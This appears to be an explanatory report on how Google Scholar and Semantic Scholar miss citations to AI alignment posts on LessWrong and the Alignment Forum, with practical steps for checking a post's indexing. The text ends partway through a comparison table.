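# How citation databases miss alignment research published on forums

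## What a citation database records, and where alignment research appears

A citation database records scholarly works and counts how often other recorded works cite them. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar are two free examples. Both developed around journal articles, conference papers, theses and similar works. But researchers publish much of AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend and avoid harmful outcomes, as posts on two linked web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Papers cite these posts, but the databases may not count those citations. A post with no recorded citations may have had no influence on the academic literature, or it may have had a lot of influence but no database entry for the citations to attach to.

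### The two forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded LessWrong in 2009 for readers of his essays on human rationality, and AI has since become one of its main subjects. Anyone can open an account, but moderators assess each newcomer's first post or comment and may reject it. According to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, moderators hold newcomers who write about AI to a particularly high standard.

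The LessWrong team opened the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a narrower venue for alignment research. Its beta version was announced on 10 July and it officially launched on 29 October, according to the *AI Alignment Forum* entry on the EA Forum, a related site for the effective altruism movement. Only members can post directly to the Alignment Forum, and there were about 50 to 100 of them when the administrators wrote its *Welcome & FAQ!* in 2021. Others can post on LessWrong and hope that a member or an administrator promotes the piece, or submit it to the Alignment Forum and wait up to three days for a decision. A submission appears on LessWrong immediately, whether or not it is accepted.

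Every Alignment Forum post also appears automatically on LessWrong. The two sites share a codebase and a database, and an administrator, replying to a complaint in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, called the Forum's content "a strict subset" of LessWrong's. The same text can therefore have two web addresses, and one bibliography may list it under LessWrong while another lists it under the Alignment Forum.

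Neither site has journal-style peer review. A journal editor or conference chair picks reviewers, who read a manuscript before publication and advise on whether to accept it. Forum writers usually publish first, and readers can then comment and vote the post up or down. The score, called karma, helps determine how prominently the site shows the post. LessWrong generally advises users to upvote what they want to see more of, and some users' votes count for more, depending on the votes they have themselves received. Nobody has a duty to check a proof or rerun an experiment. The Alignment Forum's administrators do liken this "distributed rating of quality" to peer review, though they put "peer review" in quotation marks.

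The Forum is still hard to get into. The academic who made the complaint had applied for membership three times without a reply, and reported that it was easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than a post onto the Forum. The administrator answered that members act more as curators than as authors, and that almost all the researchers consulted at the start had refused to take part in an open forum. This selection determines whether a piece belongs on the Forum, but doesn't give it a journal or proceedings title that a later bibliography could name.

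### arXiv, Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar

A preprint is a paper made public before or without peer review. Most AI researchers post theirs on arXiv, a server that opened in 1991. Its moderators screen submissions but do not referee them, and each paper gets a permanent identifier and a page with its title, authors, abstract and date. Librarians recommend such servers to authors who want Google Scholar to find their work. Lawrence Technological University's *Academic Profiles* says this is because Google is more likely to crawl these servers regularly.

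Google Scholar, which Google released in 2004, is a search engine for scholarly literature. Its software visits websites, collects papers and extracts their titles, authors and references. Google calls it "primarily a search of academic papers" in its *Search Help*. Google adds new papers several times a week but usually takes six to nine months or longer to correct an existing entry. A paper's citation count can fall, for instance when a citing paper disappears from the web.

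The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle launched Semantic Scholar in 2015. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) puts its size at about 205 million papers and 2.4 billion citation links, drawn from more than 50 sources, including arXiv. *The OpenCitations Index* (2024) gives a later figure of more than 214 million papers. The institute has published much of Semantic Scholar's method and some of its code. Google publishes instructions for webmasters but far less about how Google Scholar's software works, so descriptions of it are often inferences.

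### How a citation comes to be counted

Three things must happen for a citation to add to a work's citation count. The database must hold a *record* of the cited work, an entry that citations can attach to. The citing paper must contain a usable *reference*, a bibliography entry that points to the work. Software must then link the reference to the record, a step called *reference matching*.

An ordinary arXiv paper passes through all three without trouble. One example is *Risks from learned optimization in advanced machine learning systems*, a 2019 preprint by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors. It is item 11 in the bibliography of *Understanding AI alignment research*, a 2022 survey of the field's literature by Kirchner, Smith and colleagues. The path is easier to trace in Semantic Scholar, whose method is the better documented of the two.

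The record comes from arXiv. Sources like arXiv typically supply a title, the authors' names, a venue and a date, often with a link to the PDF, and Semantic Scholar assigns the paper an ID. If a publisher supplies a second version, a trained model compares titles, abstracts and author names to determine whether the two are the same work. Google Scholar also groups the versions of a work and pools the citations to them, under the policy in its *Publisher Support*.

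The survey by Kirchner and colleagues is also on arXiv, so Semantic Scholar can process its PDF. Software extracts the text, finds the bibliography and splits each entry into its elements. Item 11 contains five authors, a full title, a year and an arXiv number, which is all a program needs to identify the cited paper.

To find a match, the software scores how similar that entry is to the papers on record. Kinney and colleagues describe the method as fuzzy matching on title and authors, so a small difference in spelling or punctuation need not prevent a link. When the match succeeds, the database stores a citation from the survey to the Hubinger paper, and that paper's citation count rises.

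Google Scholar works in broadly the same way. According to its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters*, software identifies the references, nobody enters or corrects them by hand, and a record with the wrong title or author may fail to match correct references.

Items 18 and 23 in the same bibliography are forum posts. Item 18, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, has "Alignment Forum" where a journal title would go and no web address. Item 23, Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*, includes its LessWrong address.

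Either post can fail at the first step, because the database may have no record of it. The forums are neither academic publishers nor preprint servers, and Google's guidelines call for websites that consist mainly of scholarly articles. A garbled reference or a missed match loses one citation, but a missing record loses all of the post's citations, however carefully other authors cite it. Google Scholar partly remedies this with citation-only records, which are entries for works that papers have cited but Google has not found online. These entries appear in search results with the label "citation" and no link.

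The reference may be at fault instead. An author may link to a post in the text without listing it in the bibliography, or may list it with wrong details. Kirchner and colleagues date Arnold's announcement of the Alignment Forum's beta to 2022, although it appeared in July 2018. They probably entered the year they consulted the page. Software that matches references by title and authors may still identify the post, but it can't use the wrong year to confirm the match.

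According to a library guide from George Mason University, Google Scholar's "Cited by" figure counts citations in other publications that Google Scholar has indexed. A forum post that builds on an earlier one therefore adds nothing to the earlier post's count unless Google Scholar has indexed the newer post too. LessWrong's moderators encourage newcomers to link to previous discussions on the site, so much of the visible influence of forum research takes the form of links between posts.

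Matching can fail even when both the record and the reference exist. Some forum authors use pseudonyms, including one of the most prolific writers in the survey, who has 44 articles on the foundations of alignment and appears there only as "Diffractor". If a citing author prints a real name where the forum page shows a username, the match depends on the title alone. Titles can also be similar. For example, *Embedded Agents* is a well-known post, and *Embedded Agency* is the series by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. These risks are inferred from the published method rather than from measured error rates.

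### How much writing is at stake

Kirchner and colleagues collected writing on alignment from forums, arXiv, blogs and other sources in the first half of 2022. For their analysis, they copied the forum posts on 21 March, leaving out meetup notices.

| Source | Items collected |
|---|---|
| Papers on arXiv | 707 |
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Full-length manuscripts outside arXiv | 372 |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
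| LessWrong posts, as a comparison set | 28,259 |

By these figures, the Alignment Forum held three posts for every alignment paper on arXiv, but a post and a paper are not equal units. The Forum's administrators welcome any thought that a researcher would raise at a workshop or with a colleague in the lab, so a post can be anything from a brief puzzle to a long report. Kirchner and colleagues note that authors cross-post or announce a substantial fraction of blog posts and reports on the Forum, so one piece of research may appear in the table twice. The LessWrong figure includes posts on every subject the site covers, not just alignment. Adding it to the Forum's total would count the Forum's posts twice, since they all appear on LessWrong as well.

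The arXiv figure is the least certain in the table. Kirchner and colleagues built that list by hand, starting from a 2020 bibliography, and noticed that the number of papers dropped sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept rising. Suspecting a gap in their collection, they trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers, ran it over arXiv's artificial intelligence section and added 4,621 more. With those included, arXiv papers outnumber Forum posts by roughly five to two. The classifier was only moderately accurate. When tested on telling alignment papers from the other papers they cite, it scored 0.75, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Some of the additions are surely marginal, but the three-to-one ratio plainly depends on how broadly one defines alignment research on arXiv. The Forum's own total is more certain, and it agrees with the administrators' estimate of about two thousand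 posts in 2021.

All of these counts give a sense of scale for 2022 and should not be taken as current totals. Output on the two platforms had grown from fewer than 20 articles a year to more than 400 by the time of the survey, and Kirchner and colleagues cautioned that their description of the field might soon be out of date.

The pattern of who published where may have changed less than the totals. Theoretical work on the foundations of alignment, human values and governance tended to appear on the Alignment Forum, while applied work on trained agents and language models tended to appear on arXiv. A few people wrote a disproportionate share of the foundations cluster: Stuart Armstrong had 154 articles, Garrabrant 95 and Demski 94. A database that records arXiv and misses the forums would therefore make the field look smaller and more applied than it was, and would omit most of what certain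 individuals had written.

### Who relies on the counts

Hiring committees and grant reviewers often look at citation counts, if only to form a first impression of a candidate they do not know. In *Determining who has cited a work*, librarians at the University of Nevada, Reno describe citation counts as a measure of credibility and caution that they are probably incomplete. Citation counts come up in the alignment community as well. When the academic in the membership dispute asked whether their track record met the Forum's standard, the evidence included a Google Scholar profile.

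Literature reviews depend on the same databases, though less visibly. Elicit, a search tool for literature reviewers, gets its 138 million papers from Semantic Scholar, PubMed and OpenAlex, so a reviewer who searches only Elicit will not find a post that is missing from all three. Google Scholar uses citation counts as an important factor in ranking search results, so a work whose citations go uncounted appears lower in the results, where fewer people who might cite it are likely to see it.

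The problem is worst for funders and others who compare research organisations, because organisations differ in where their staff publish. Garrabrant and Demski both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose theoretical research the Forum's administrators used as their example of one kind of post. Someone who compared the institute with a university laboratory using only Google Scholar citation counts would be measuring publishing habits as much as influence.

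## Checking whether a forum post is in Google Scholar

Anyone judging a forum post's citation count in Google Scholar should first check that the post has a record there. Google publishes the conditions under which its software builds records from web pages. They cover what kind of site it is, how accessible each article is, and how a page states its title, author and date. A typical forum post easily meets the access conditions but only partly meets the others.

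### Google's rules, applied to a forum post

Google Scholar's guidelines for webmasters require a site to consist primarily of scholarly articles. These include journal papers, conference papers, dissertations, technical reports, preprints and drafts, but not news stories, magazine articles, book reviews or editorials. LessWrong fails this condition on any ordinary reading because its users post on whatever subjects they like, and one excellent technical post doesn't change that. The Alignment Forum has a better case because many of its posts would pass for technical reports or drafts of papers, although its administrators also welcome puzzles and half-formed ideas.

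Google doesn't explain how large a share counts as "primarily", or whether a person or a program decides. The condition also seems to conflict with Google Scholar's help page, where Google claims to cover "scholarly articles available anywhere across the web" and says it indexes papers, not journals. A post on a site that fails the condition may therefore still get a record. If it doesn't, Google won't make an exception to its guidelines at the author's request.

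Google Scholar also requires that people who arrive from a search can see either the full text or the complete abstract without signing in, dismissing a pop-up or clicking anything. They must be able to read the whole abstract without scrolling. Forum posts generally meet these requirements because anyone can read them without an account and the text starts just below the title. Few have a formal abstract, but Google accepts the full text instead. Posts that only announce a report and link to it on another site are the likely exceptions, since the forum page may contain neither the report nor its abstract.

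Each article also needs its own web address. A single post meets this requirement too, but a long work published in instalments does not fit it well, because Google can't combine sections of one paper that sit in separate files. A series that readers treat as one work would be indexed as several, if at all.

Google's software must then be able to find the page. The guidelines recommend that readers be able to reach any article from the homepage by following at most ten simple links, and that sites with thousands of papers list them by date. Navigation that depends on JavaScript makes articles harder to find. The forums rely heavily on JavaScript, but this may not matter much in practice, because Google says Scholar fetches pages in a similar way to its ordinary search engine. If an ordinary Google search finds a post, Scholar's software can probably reach it too.

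The main difficulty is the bibliographic data. Google requires a title, at least one author and a publication date, and it prefers to take them from metadata tags, which are hidden, machine-readable fields in a web page. It accepts several naming schemes for these tags. In Highwire Press, the scheme it mentions first, the three tags are `citation_title`, `citation_author` and `citation_publication_date`. If any of the three is missing, Google processes the page as though it had no tags.

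The guidelines ask webmasters to describe an article as other papers would cite it. This is simple for a journal article, because the tags have fields for the journal, volume and first page. There are also fields for a technical report's institution and report number. A forum post usually has only a title, author and date, so an error in any of these leaves the software little else to identify the post by. Google also asks for the first author's full name, though the guidelines don't forbid a pseudonym.

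When a page has no tags, the software uses the layout to identify the paper's details. Google advises webmasters to make the title the largest text at the top of the page and to put the authors directly before or after it, in type smaller than the title but larger than the body. The title can be a first- or second-level heading, and the authors can be a third-level heading. An unpublished paper should give its full date on a separate line.

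A forum post has its title in large type near the top, so it probably meets the first of these conventions. But forums tend to print the author's name in small type, next to the date and the score, while the section headings inside the post may be much larger. Google warns that its software can misidentify other large text on the page as the authors or the title.

If the software mistakes a site's name for the title of every paper on it, many of the papers may never get a record, because Google often treats documents with the same title as duplicates. A forum could have most of its posts left out this way and a few listed under the wrong title.

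Google also says that an article's bibliography should have a standard heading such as "References" and that each entry should be a formal citation in a common format. Most forum posts have no bibliography and cite earlier work through links in the text. Google warns that a paper can rank lower in search results or be left out if the software misreads its references. Even if a post gets a record, it may add nothing to the citation counts of the works it links to.

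### How a post can appear anyway

These rules apply to pages that Google's software has crawled. According to Google Scholar's help page, a post can also have a citation-only record. Google doesn't state a minimum number of references for creating one, so a single paper that lists the post properly in its references may be enough.

Google uses the "[citation]" label for works it hasn't found online, which is misleading for a forum post that anyone can read there. The label means only that Google Scholar has not connected the reference to a page in its own collection. The record can still have a citation count, and someone assessing the post should take that count seriously. The count is easy to miss because unticking the "include citations" box in the search results hides every record of this kind.

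A citation-only record depends on what other authors typed, so one post may have more than one record. If one paper lists a post under the author's username and another uses the real name and a shortened title, Google Scholar might create two records and divide the citations between them. Google does not document how often this happens, but Gwern Branwen, an essayist well known on LessWrong, reports that he sometimes has to merge entries for his own work because Google Scholar has treated citations of one piece as citations of different works.

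An author could also turn a forum post into a PDF, put it on a personal website and link to it from a publications page, as Google Scholar's guidelines recommend for individuals. The title should be in large type at the top of the first page, with the authors on a separate line below it, and the paper should end with a bibliography. Google expects its software to find such a file within several weeks. The new record would be for the PDF, so a reference that links only to the forum post would have to be matched to it by title and author. Posting a version on arXiv would also produce a record, but it would take the author more work and involve more screening.

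### The EA Forum in November 2022

Google Scholar has listed some posts from the EA Forum, which runs on the same software as LessWrong. In *Google Scholar is now listing (some) EA Forum posts*, Slattery (2022) described a 9 November search for behavioural science research that returned posts from the forum with the wrong titles. He couldn't tell whether Google was listing every post or only some, or why one particular post came top in a search for "effective altruism".

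A user called DAOMaxi, who works in search engine optimisation, replied a few hours later that Google Scholar listed about 48 links from the EA Forum. The figure came from Google's "site:" operator, which restricts a search to one website. Google advises against using the operator to measure coverage, so the figure is good evidence that some posts were listed but not a reliable count of them.

Two other replies concerned alignment research directly. Erich Grunewald wrote that posts from the Alignment Forum had been visible in Google Scholar "for some time". Alexander Saeri got results like Slattery's when he searched for "alignment forum" and none when he searched for "less wrong". The second search proves little because it looked for a phrase rather than for posts on the site. A LessWrong post on reward functions may not contain the words "less wrong", which also appear in many unrelated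 papers. The replies suggest that Google Scholar had records for some Alignment Forum posts by late 2022, but they don't show whether it had any for LessWrong posts.

These are the latest dated observations of forum posts in Google Scholar available for this report. They come from a discussion between 9 and 14 November 2022, so they can't replace a live check in 2026.

The participants also guessed at explanations. DAOMaxi thought that Google's software could recognise scholarly writing on an ordinary website, and that the titles were wrong because the pages lacked metadata tags. Alex Herwix suggested that Google had found the EA Forum posts because academics, himself included, had cited them in their papers.

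DAOMaxi's explanation accounts for the wrong titles better than Herwix's does. People who cite a post normally copy its title from the page, so a record based on bibliographies should usually have the title mostly right. Software that infers the title from the layout of an untagged page could easily extract the wrong text. The "site:" search also supports DAOMaxi's explanation, since it found entries linked to the EA Forum's address, and a citation-only record has no link to a page. Herwix could still be right about how Google first found the posts, because a citation could have led its software to a page that it then parsed incorrectly.

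Some of DAOMaxi's other claims go beyond Google's documentation. DAOMaxi said that Google counts links to an article as citations, which would explain the odd ranking that puzzled Slattery. Google's guidelines discuss references between papers but don't indicate that ordinary web links count. DAOMaxi also described submitting an article to Google Scholar by hand. The help page has no form for getting a paper into the search results and refers authors to their publisher, their institution's repository or their own website. DAOMaxi did acknowledge that only Google knows how its software works.

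Another participant, Eric Herboso, wondered whether the listings might affect which EA Forum posts Wikipedia's editors would accept as reliable sources. A listing is weak grounds for accepting a post, because Google's software adds papers automatically and a record doesn't show whether anyone has checked the argument.

### Whether the forums supply metadata tags

JP Addison, who was considering the change for the EA Forum, took up the suggestion of adding tags. For Slattery's own post, the three required ones would look like this:

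```html
<meta name="citation_title" content="Google Scholar is now listing (some) EA Forum posts">
<meta name="citation_author" content="Slattery, Peter">
<meta name="citation_publication_date" content="2022/11/9">
```

The forum already stores this information, so its software could fill in the tags for every post automatically. Addison worried that this might look to Google like an attempt to spam the database, since most posts on the EA Forum aren't academic. Choosing the academic ones by hand would be tedious and would probably miss many. DAOMaxi recommended tagging everything and letting Google ignore what it didn't want, and estimated that more posts might start to appear within one to three months.

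Addison asked for a source, but DAOMaxi could cite only professional experience. Google's guidelines don't guarantee that its software will simply skip unsuitable pages on a site that tags everything, and they state that breaking the content rules can lead to exclusion. But they don't describe a penalty for tagging ordinary posts, so the risk is unclear. As a compromise, LessWrong users have suggested that their site tag only the posts that moderators select as especially good.

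The method can work on a website that is neither a journal nor a repository. Branwen got his personal site into Google Scholar by adding ten tags to its pages. He copied the idea from the websites of the physicist Michael Nielsen, which he knew Google Scholar already listed. Three of the ten are the title, author and date tags that Google requires. Two more give the address of the full text and mark it as open to everyone. The other five describe the page to social media services and similar software.

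Branwen wasn't sure which of the ten tags mattered. Google's guidelines require the first three and don't mention the other seven. He remembered doing nothing else to get his site listed, and he suspected that Google Scholar found the pages through Google's ordinary crawling. This is only one case, though, and the tags might work less well on a general forum such as LessWrong. Branwen's personal site is mostly long, heavily referenced essays, which makes it closer to Google's idea of a scholarly website.

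LessWrong users have also requested a citation button, which would help people write correct references to posts. Metadata tags serve a different purpose: they help Google's software build the record that a reference must match.

Whether either forum now supplies the tags is unconfirmed. At the end of the 2022 discussion, Addison was willing to put the change live, but nobody said that it had gone live. Both sites run on ForumMagnum, public software that the LessWrong team wrote in 2017, according to its README. The README has no mention of citation tags. A change for one site need not reach the other, because, according to the README, developers release the code to LessWrong and the EA Forum separately, and each installation has a setting for the type of forum it runs.

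Anyone can check a post's citation tags in about a minute. Google advises webmasters to open several articles and view their HTML source, the code that the server sends to the browser. Most browsers offer this as "View page source". Searching the code for `citation_title` will show whether the title tag is there, and the author and date tags should be nearby. It helps to try a few posts on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, including an old one and one with several authors. Google asks for a separate tag for each author, and a page might have the right title but leave out a co-author.

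Finding the tags would rule out one common reason for a post having no record, but it would not prove that the post has one. On very large sites, Google may take several years to reread pages it already holds, so old mistakes can remain after the site has fixed them.

### Auditing a set of posts by title

You can check one post by searching Google Scholar for its title in quotation marks. In its Scholar guidelines, Google recommends searching for several dozen titles this way to judge coverage of a whole forum or of one researcher's posts. Google does not provide bulk access to Scholar's records and blocks programs that download large numbers of results, so you have to run these searches by hand. You can get through a few dozen in an afternoon.

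The choice of posts matters more than the exact number. Famous posts are the most likely to have citation-only records because more papers cite them, so a sample of favourites will exaggerate coverage. For a forum, a random sample from a full list of posts is better. Someone auditing a single researcher can often check every post. In either case, the list should give each post's exact title, its date, the name shown on the page, the author's real name if public, and both web addresses if the post appears on both forums.

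The first step is to search for each post's title with the "include citations" box ticked. If the title is short or common, it helps to add the author with the "author:" operator, trying both the username and the real name. The results need careful checking because a paper that cites the post can also come up if its bibliography contains the title, and only an entry for the post itself counts as its record.

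An exact-title search can miss a post that Google Scholar lists under the wrong title, which is the error Slattery noticed. Before marking a post as absent, the checker also searches for the author's name and for an unusual sentence from the opening paragraph. The checker then enters one of four results.

| Result | What the search shows | What it means for the citation count |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No entry for the post by title, author or a distinctive sentence | Google Scholar gives no count, though papers may still cite the post |
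| Citation-only | An entry marked "[citation]" with no link to the post | The count is real, but other citations may belong to a second record |
| Listed with errors | A link to the post, with a wrong title, author or date | The count may be too low, because correct references can fail to match |
| Listed correctly | A link to the post, with the right details | The count is usable, although Google may still have missed some references |

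The record should also include the citation count and the date of the search. A post and a paper based on it can share a title, so an entry that leads to arXiv or to a PDF elsewhere should be recorded separately from the four results. Opening "All versions" shows whether Google has grouped that entry with the forum post.

A small sample also limits the precision of the estimate. If an audit of 40 randomly chosen posts finds records for 10 of them, the best estimate of coverage is 25%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 40%. If the audit finds none, coverage could still be as high as about 7%. Kirchner and colleagues collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum in 2022, and 7% of those would be roughly 150 posts. An audit of this size is enough to distinguish a forum that Google Scholar mostly covers from one it mostly misses, but not to reliably detect a handful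 of listed posts.

Google gives two reasons not to trust the number of results from a "site:" search, the shortcut DAOMaxi used. First, the operator searches only the primary version of each work, which is the one Google Scholar chooses to represent all the copies it has found. If that is a publisher's copy, a search of the forum's address may miss the post. A search of LessWrong could also miss a post if Google chose the Alignment Forum's copy, and vice versa. Second, the number is usually an estimate from a small fraction of the database, provided to help people refine their searches, so it can be wrong even for the records the operator does cover.

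The operator is still useful for finding errors. Google suggests running a "site:" search, going to the tenth page of results or later, and checking whether the titles and authors there are right. A forum with only a few dozen listed posts won't have that many pages, so it makes sense to read every result. Entries with the wrong title will show up there even when a search for the correct title fails. If most of the details are wrong, Google's software is probably misreading the forum's pages. If the details are right but most of the sample is missing, Google advises looking for a crawling problem, as long as the site meets its rules on content. It is unclear whether LessWrong meets them.

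Authors can't directly correct errors in a paper's details on Google Scholar. On its help page, Google Scholar advises them to contact the owner of the website that the record came from, which here means the forum's administrators. A useful report would include the post's address, the wrong details, the correct ones, and whether the page source contains the three required tags.

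## Checking whether a forum post is in Semantic Scholar

Semantic Scholar builds its records mainly from information that publishers and archives supply and from PDFs that its software collects. An ordinary forum post comes with neither, so it normally has no record. Exceptions are possible, and they are easier to investigate than in Google Scholar because Semantic Scholar's developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has published much of its method and lets anyone query the data.

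### Where a web-only post drops out

*About Semantic Scholar*, a page on Ai2's website, lists publisher partnerships, data providers and web crawls as Semantic Scholar's sources of papers. The data providers include arXiv, the medical index PubMed, and Crossref, a non-profit organisation where publishers register their articles. Kinney and colleagues don't list LessWrong or the Alignment Forum as sources, and forum authors don't normally register posts with Crossref. So nobody supplies the title, author and date that the software could use to create a record.

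The web crawler probably doesn't get around this, because the published method uses it to collect PDFs. Ammar, Groeneveld and colleagues (2018) explain in *Construction of the Literature Graph in Semantic Scholar* that papers from the crawler arrive without metadata, so the software has to extract the title, authors and references from the PDF. A forum post is a web page with no PDF, so it would drop out before extraction begins. This is an inference, since the developers don't discuss forum posts. Kinney and colleagues don't mention metadata tags either, so adding them to the forums' pages might help with Google Scholar but not with Semantic Scholar.

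Extraction from a PDF takes three steps. A PDF stores instructions for placing characters on a page, so the software first works out the words and their order. A model then marks regions such as paragraphs, tables and figures on an image of each page. Another model labels the words by role, such as title, author name, section heading or bibliography. Semantic Scholar builds its citation links from the labelled bibliography, so a forum post adds nothing to the citation counts of the works it cites.

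The model that merges duplicate records compares only records with similar titles. A record for a forum post would probably have no abstract, so the model would have little to compare besides the title and author. If the author later put the work on arXiv under a very different title, the model might never compare the two records.

### How the software matches a reference to a record

Kinney and colleagues don't give a cut-off for the fuzzy matching of references in the live database. But *S2ORC* (Lo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact rule for the research corpus of the same name, which Ai2 built from Semantic Scholar. The rule compares titles alone.

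The software puts each title in lower case, removes special characters and breaks the title into overlapping fragments of three characters. The word "agents", for example, gives "age", "gen", "ent" and "nts". If $N_1$ is the set of fragments in the reference's title and $N_2$ the set in the record's title, the software calculates

$$J = \frac{|N_1 \cap N_2|}{|N_1 \cup N_2|}, \qquad C = \frac{|N_1 \cap N_2|}{\min(|N_1|, |N_2|)}, \qquad S = \frac{2JC}{J + C}$$

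$J$ is the number of fragments the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct fragments in both titles combined. $C$ is the number of shared fragments divided by the number in the shorter title. $S$ is a kind of average of $J$ and $C$. The software links the reference to the record with the highest $S$, but only if that $S$ is above 0.8.

This rule can only just distinguish *Embedded Agents* from *Embedded Agency*. Each title has 13 fragments, counting the space as a character, and they share 11, so $J$ is 11/15, $C$ is 11/13 and $S$ is about 0.79. The rule would not count a paper that cites the post as citing the series.

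Extraction errors are more likely to break the link for a short title, because a few stray words add proportionally more fragments to it. Kirchner and colleagues cite Christiano's *What failure looks like* with "Alignment Forum" where a journal title would go. If the software read those two words as part of the title, the misread version would have 36 fragments, including all 21 from the real one. $C$ would be 1, but $J$ would be only 21/36 and $S$ about 0.74, so the link would fail. When one title contains the whole of another, $S$ passes 0.8 only if the shorter has more than two-thirds as many fragments as the longer.

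Ammar and colleagues tested an earlier version of the extraction software on about 54,000 biomedical papers, counting only exact matches as correct. It scored about 89% on the titles in bibliographies, 97% on the authors and 98% on the years. It also dropped "Clinical review:" from the start of one paper's title, and the same error could remove the first half of a forum title that contains a colon. Ai2 has since changed the software, and biomedical papers presumably cite few forum posts, so these scores are only a rough guide.

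In that version, each extracted reference consisted of a title, authors, a venue and a year, with no field for a web address. Kirchner and colleagues give the LessWrong address for Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*, which identifies the exact post for a human reader but may not help Semantic Scholar at all.

### Bare records and unlinked references

In the method that Lo and colleagues describe, a reference with no matching record stays unlinked, and the software doesn't create a record for the missing work at that step. Google Scholar, by contrast, creates citation-only records from bibliographies. Ai2 may add some records from references by another process, but its developers' papers don't describe one.

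Semantic Scholar has many bare records, which contain a title and other metadata but no text. Lo and colleagues started with about 200 million records and discarded 80 million for having fewer than 100 characters of abstract and body text. They acknowledged that such records could still be useful as "cite-able nodes", meaning that citations can link to them. A bare record may come from a publisher or another database that supplied only the title, rather than from a bibliography.

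An older forum post might have a Semantic Scholar record that came from the Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that closed at the end of 2021. The database was one of Semantic Scholar's sources, and it contained other documents as well as papers. Records for posts written after it closed can't have come from there.

Unlinked references are common even for ordinary papers. The open-access PDFs in S2ORC averaged 27.6 bibliography entries, of which the software linked 19.3, or about 70%. The live database may link a larger share, because Lo and colleagues removed 95.5 million records from S2ORC before linking the references, and some of the unlinked entries may have cited works in those records.

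The share was much lower when the software worked from LaTeX files, the source code that many authors submit to arXiv, with only 6.8 of 21.9 entries linked on average. Lo and colleagues blame this mostly on physics papers, whose bibliographies often leave out titles. A reference to a forum post that gave only the author and a link would have the same problem, even if a person could easily follow it.

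### Looking up a post

The quickest check is to search Semantic Scholar for the post's title and compare the author and year in the results with the post's. According to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a bare record has its own page, with the words "No Paper Link Available" below the place for the abstract. The record can still have citations, so the count is worth checking when judging the post's influence, even though the page seems empty. An unlinked reference has no page of its own, and a title search won't find it.

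If the search finds nothing, the reader can check the reference list of a paper that cites the post. The survey by Kirchner and colleagues is a good test because it cites an arXiv paper by Hubinger and his co-authors as well as the posts by Christiano and Cotra. If the survey's page on Semantic Scholar lists the Hubinger paper and links to its page, Semantic Scholar has processed at least part of the bibliography. The reader can then look for the two posts. If a post's entry links to a page, the post has a record. If the entry is missing or doesn't lead anywhere, the reference is probably unlinked. The site's FAQ doesn't explain which of these to expect.

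The API, which lets programs request data, gives a clearer result. According to the documentation of the *Academic Graph API*, each record has two identifiers, `paperId` and `corpusId`, and `paperId` is the main one. A program can look up the survey by its arXiv number and request the works it cites. An entry with a `paperId` has a record. If the post's entry has no `paperId`, or the post isn't in the results, Semantic Scholar hasn't matched the citation to a record. The post may still have one under a badly garbled title, so it's worth searching for the author as well.

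A record's other identifiers can help explain how it got into Semantic Scholar. The sample in one copy of the *Academic Graph API* documentation includes a DOI, the permanent identifier publishers assign to an article, and a Microsoft Academic Graph number, labeled `MAG`. A forum post with a `MAG` number was probably in Microsoft's database before it closed. People who don't write code can use the API through Postman, a free testing program, with the ready-made requests from Ai2's tutorial, *Semantic Scholar API*.

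This makes it practical to audit hundreds of posts, which would take hundreds of manual searches in Google Scholar. Ai2 also publishes monthly snapshots of the whole database, and the key needed for full downloads and large numbers of requests is free. The citation snapshot contains links between papers, so it is not suited to finding unlinked references. S2ORC is more useful because it includes the bibliography entries themselves. But in January 2023 it covered the full text of only about 810,000 computer science papers, when Semantic Scholar had 9.7 million records in that field.

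An audit should note the date of each query. Kinney and colleagues warn that the API's data may change as Ai2 improves its models, and that results may come from both old and new models during a changeover. A post could therefore gain or lose citations even if no one has written or withdrawn a paper.

### Asking Semantic Scholar to add a post

Authors can ask Semantic Scholar to add a missing paper, but they need a PDF that anyone can open. The instructions are the same in the July 2023 and October 2025 copies of the *Frequently Asked Questions*. The author claims their author page, opens its settings, selects "Add Papers" and searches for the title. If the search fails, the author can submit a link to the PDF. Processing takes about two weeks, and Ai2 doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. The settings page doesn't show the progress of these requests, so the author has to search for the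 paper again later to see whether it was added.

Semantic Scholar creates author pages automatically from the publications it finds, so a researcher who has only written forum posts may have no page to claim. In the FAQ, Ai2 invites people in that position to send it a link to a PDF. Using a pseudonym could make it harder to claim a page later, because Ai2's staff ask for a full name, an affiliation and other evidence of identity.

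The form requires a PDF, so a link to the forum post won't work. Saving the post as a PDF from a web browser may not be enough. According to the FAQ, the software may reject a PDF that isn't formatted as an academic paper, or that is on a site that blocks crawlers or relies on JavaScript. Ai2 also declines non-academic papers and anything behind a login. An author who wants to try this should format the post as a paper, with a title, author names, an abstract and a bibliography, and put the PDF on a simple web page.

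Where the author hosts the file may matter as much as its format. In its FAQ, Ai2 asks for a link from "an open access source", but lists unsupported publishing sources among its reasons for rejection. It advises authors to use an approved source or a peer-reviewed journal in the Directory of Open Access Journals. A personal website may therefore not qualify, though it isn't clear how strictly Ai2 applies this to individual requests. ArXiv is safer because Semantic Scholar already takes papers from it, although arXiv's moderators would have to accept the post first.

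An accepted PDF gets its own record, and references to the post are more likely to match that record if the PDF has the post's exact title.

### How other databases compare

Two other databases that often come up in citation studies are OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and Scopus, a subscription database from the publisher Elsevier. Kinney and colleagues put OpenAlex at 205.2 million articles in early 2023, almost the same as Semantic Scholar, and Scopus at 84 million. They gave no figure for Google Scholar.

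| Database | Main sources | Format required | Reference to an unknown work | Access to the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | Websites that Google crawls | Web page or PDF with identifiable title, author and date | May create a citation-only record | Search by hand; no API or bulk download |
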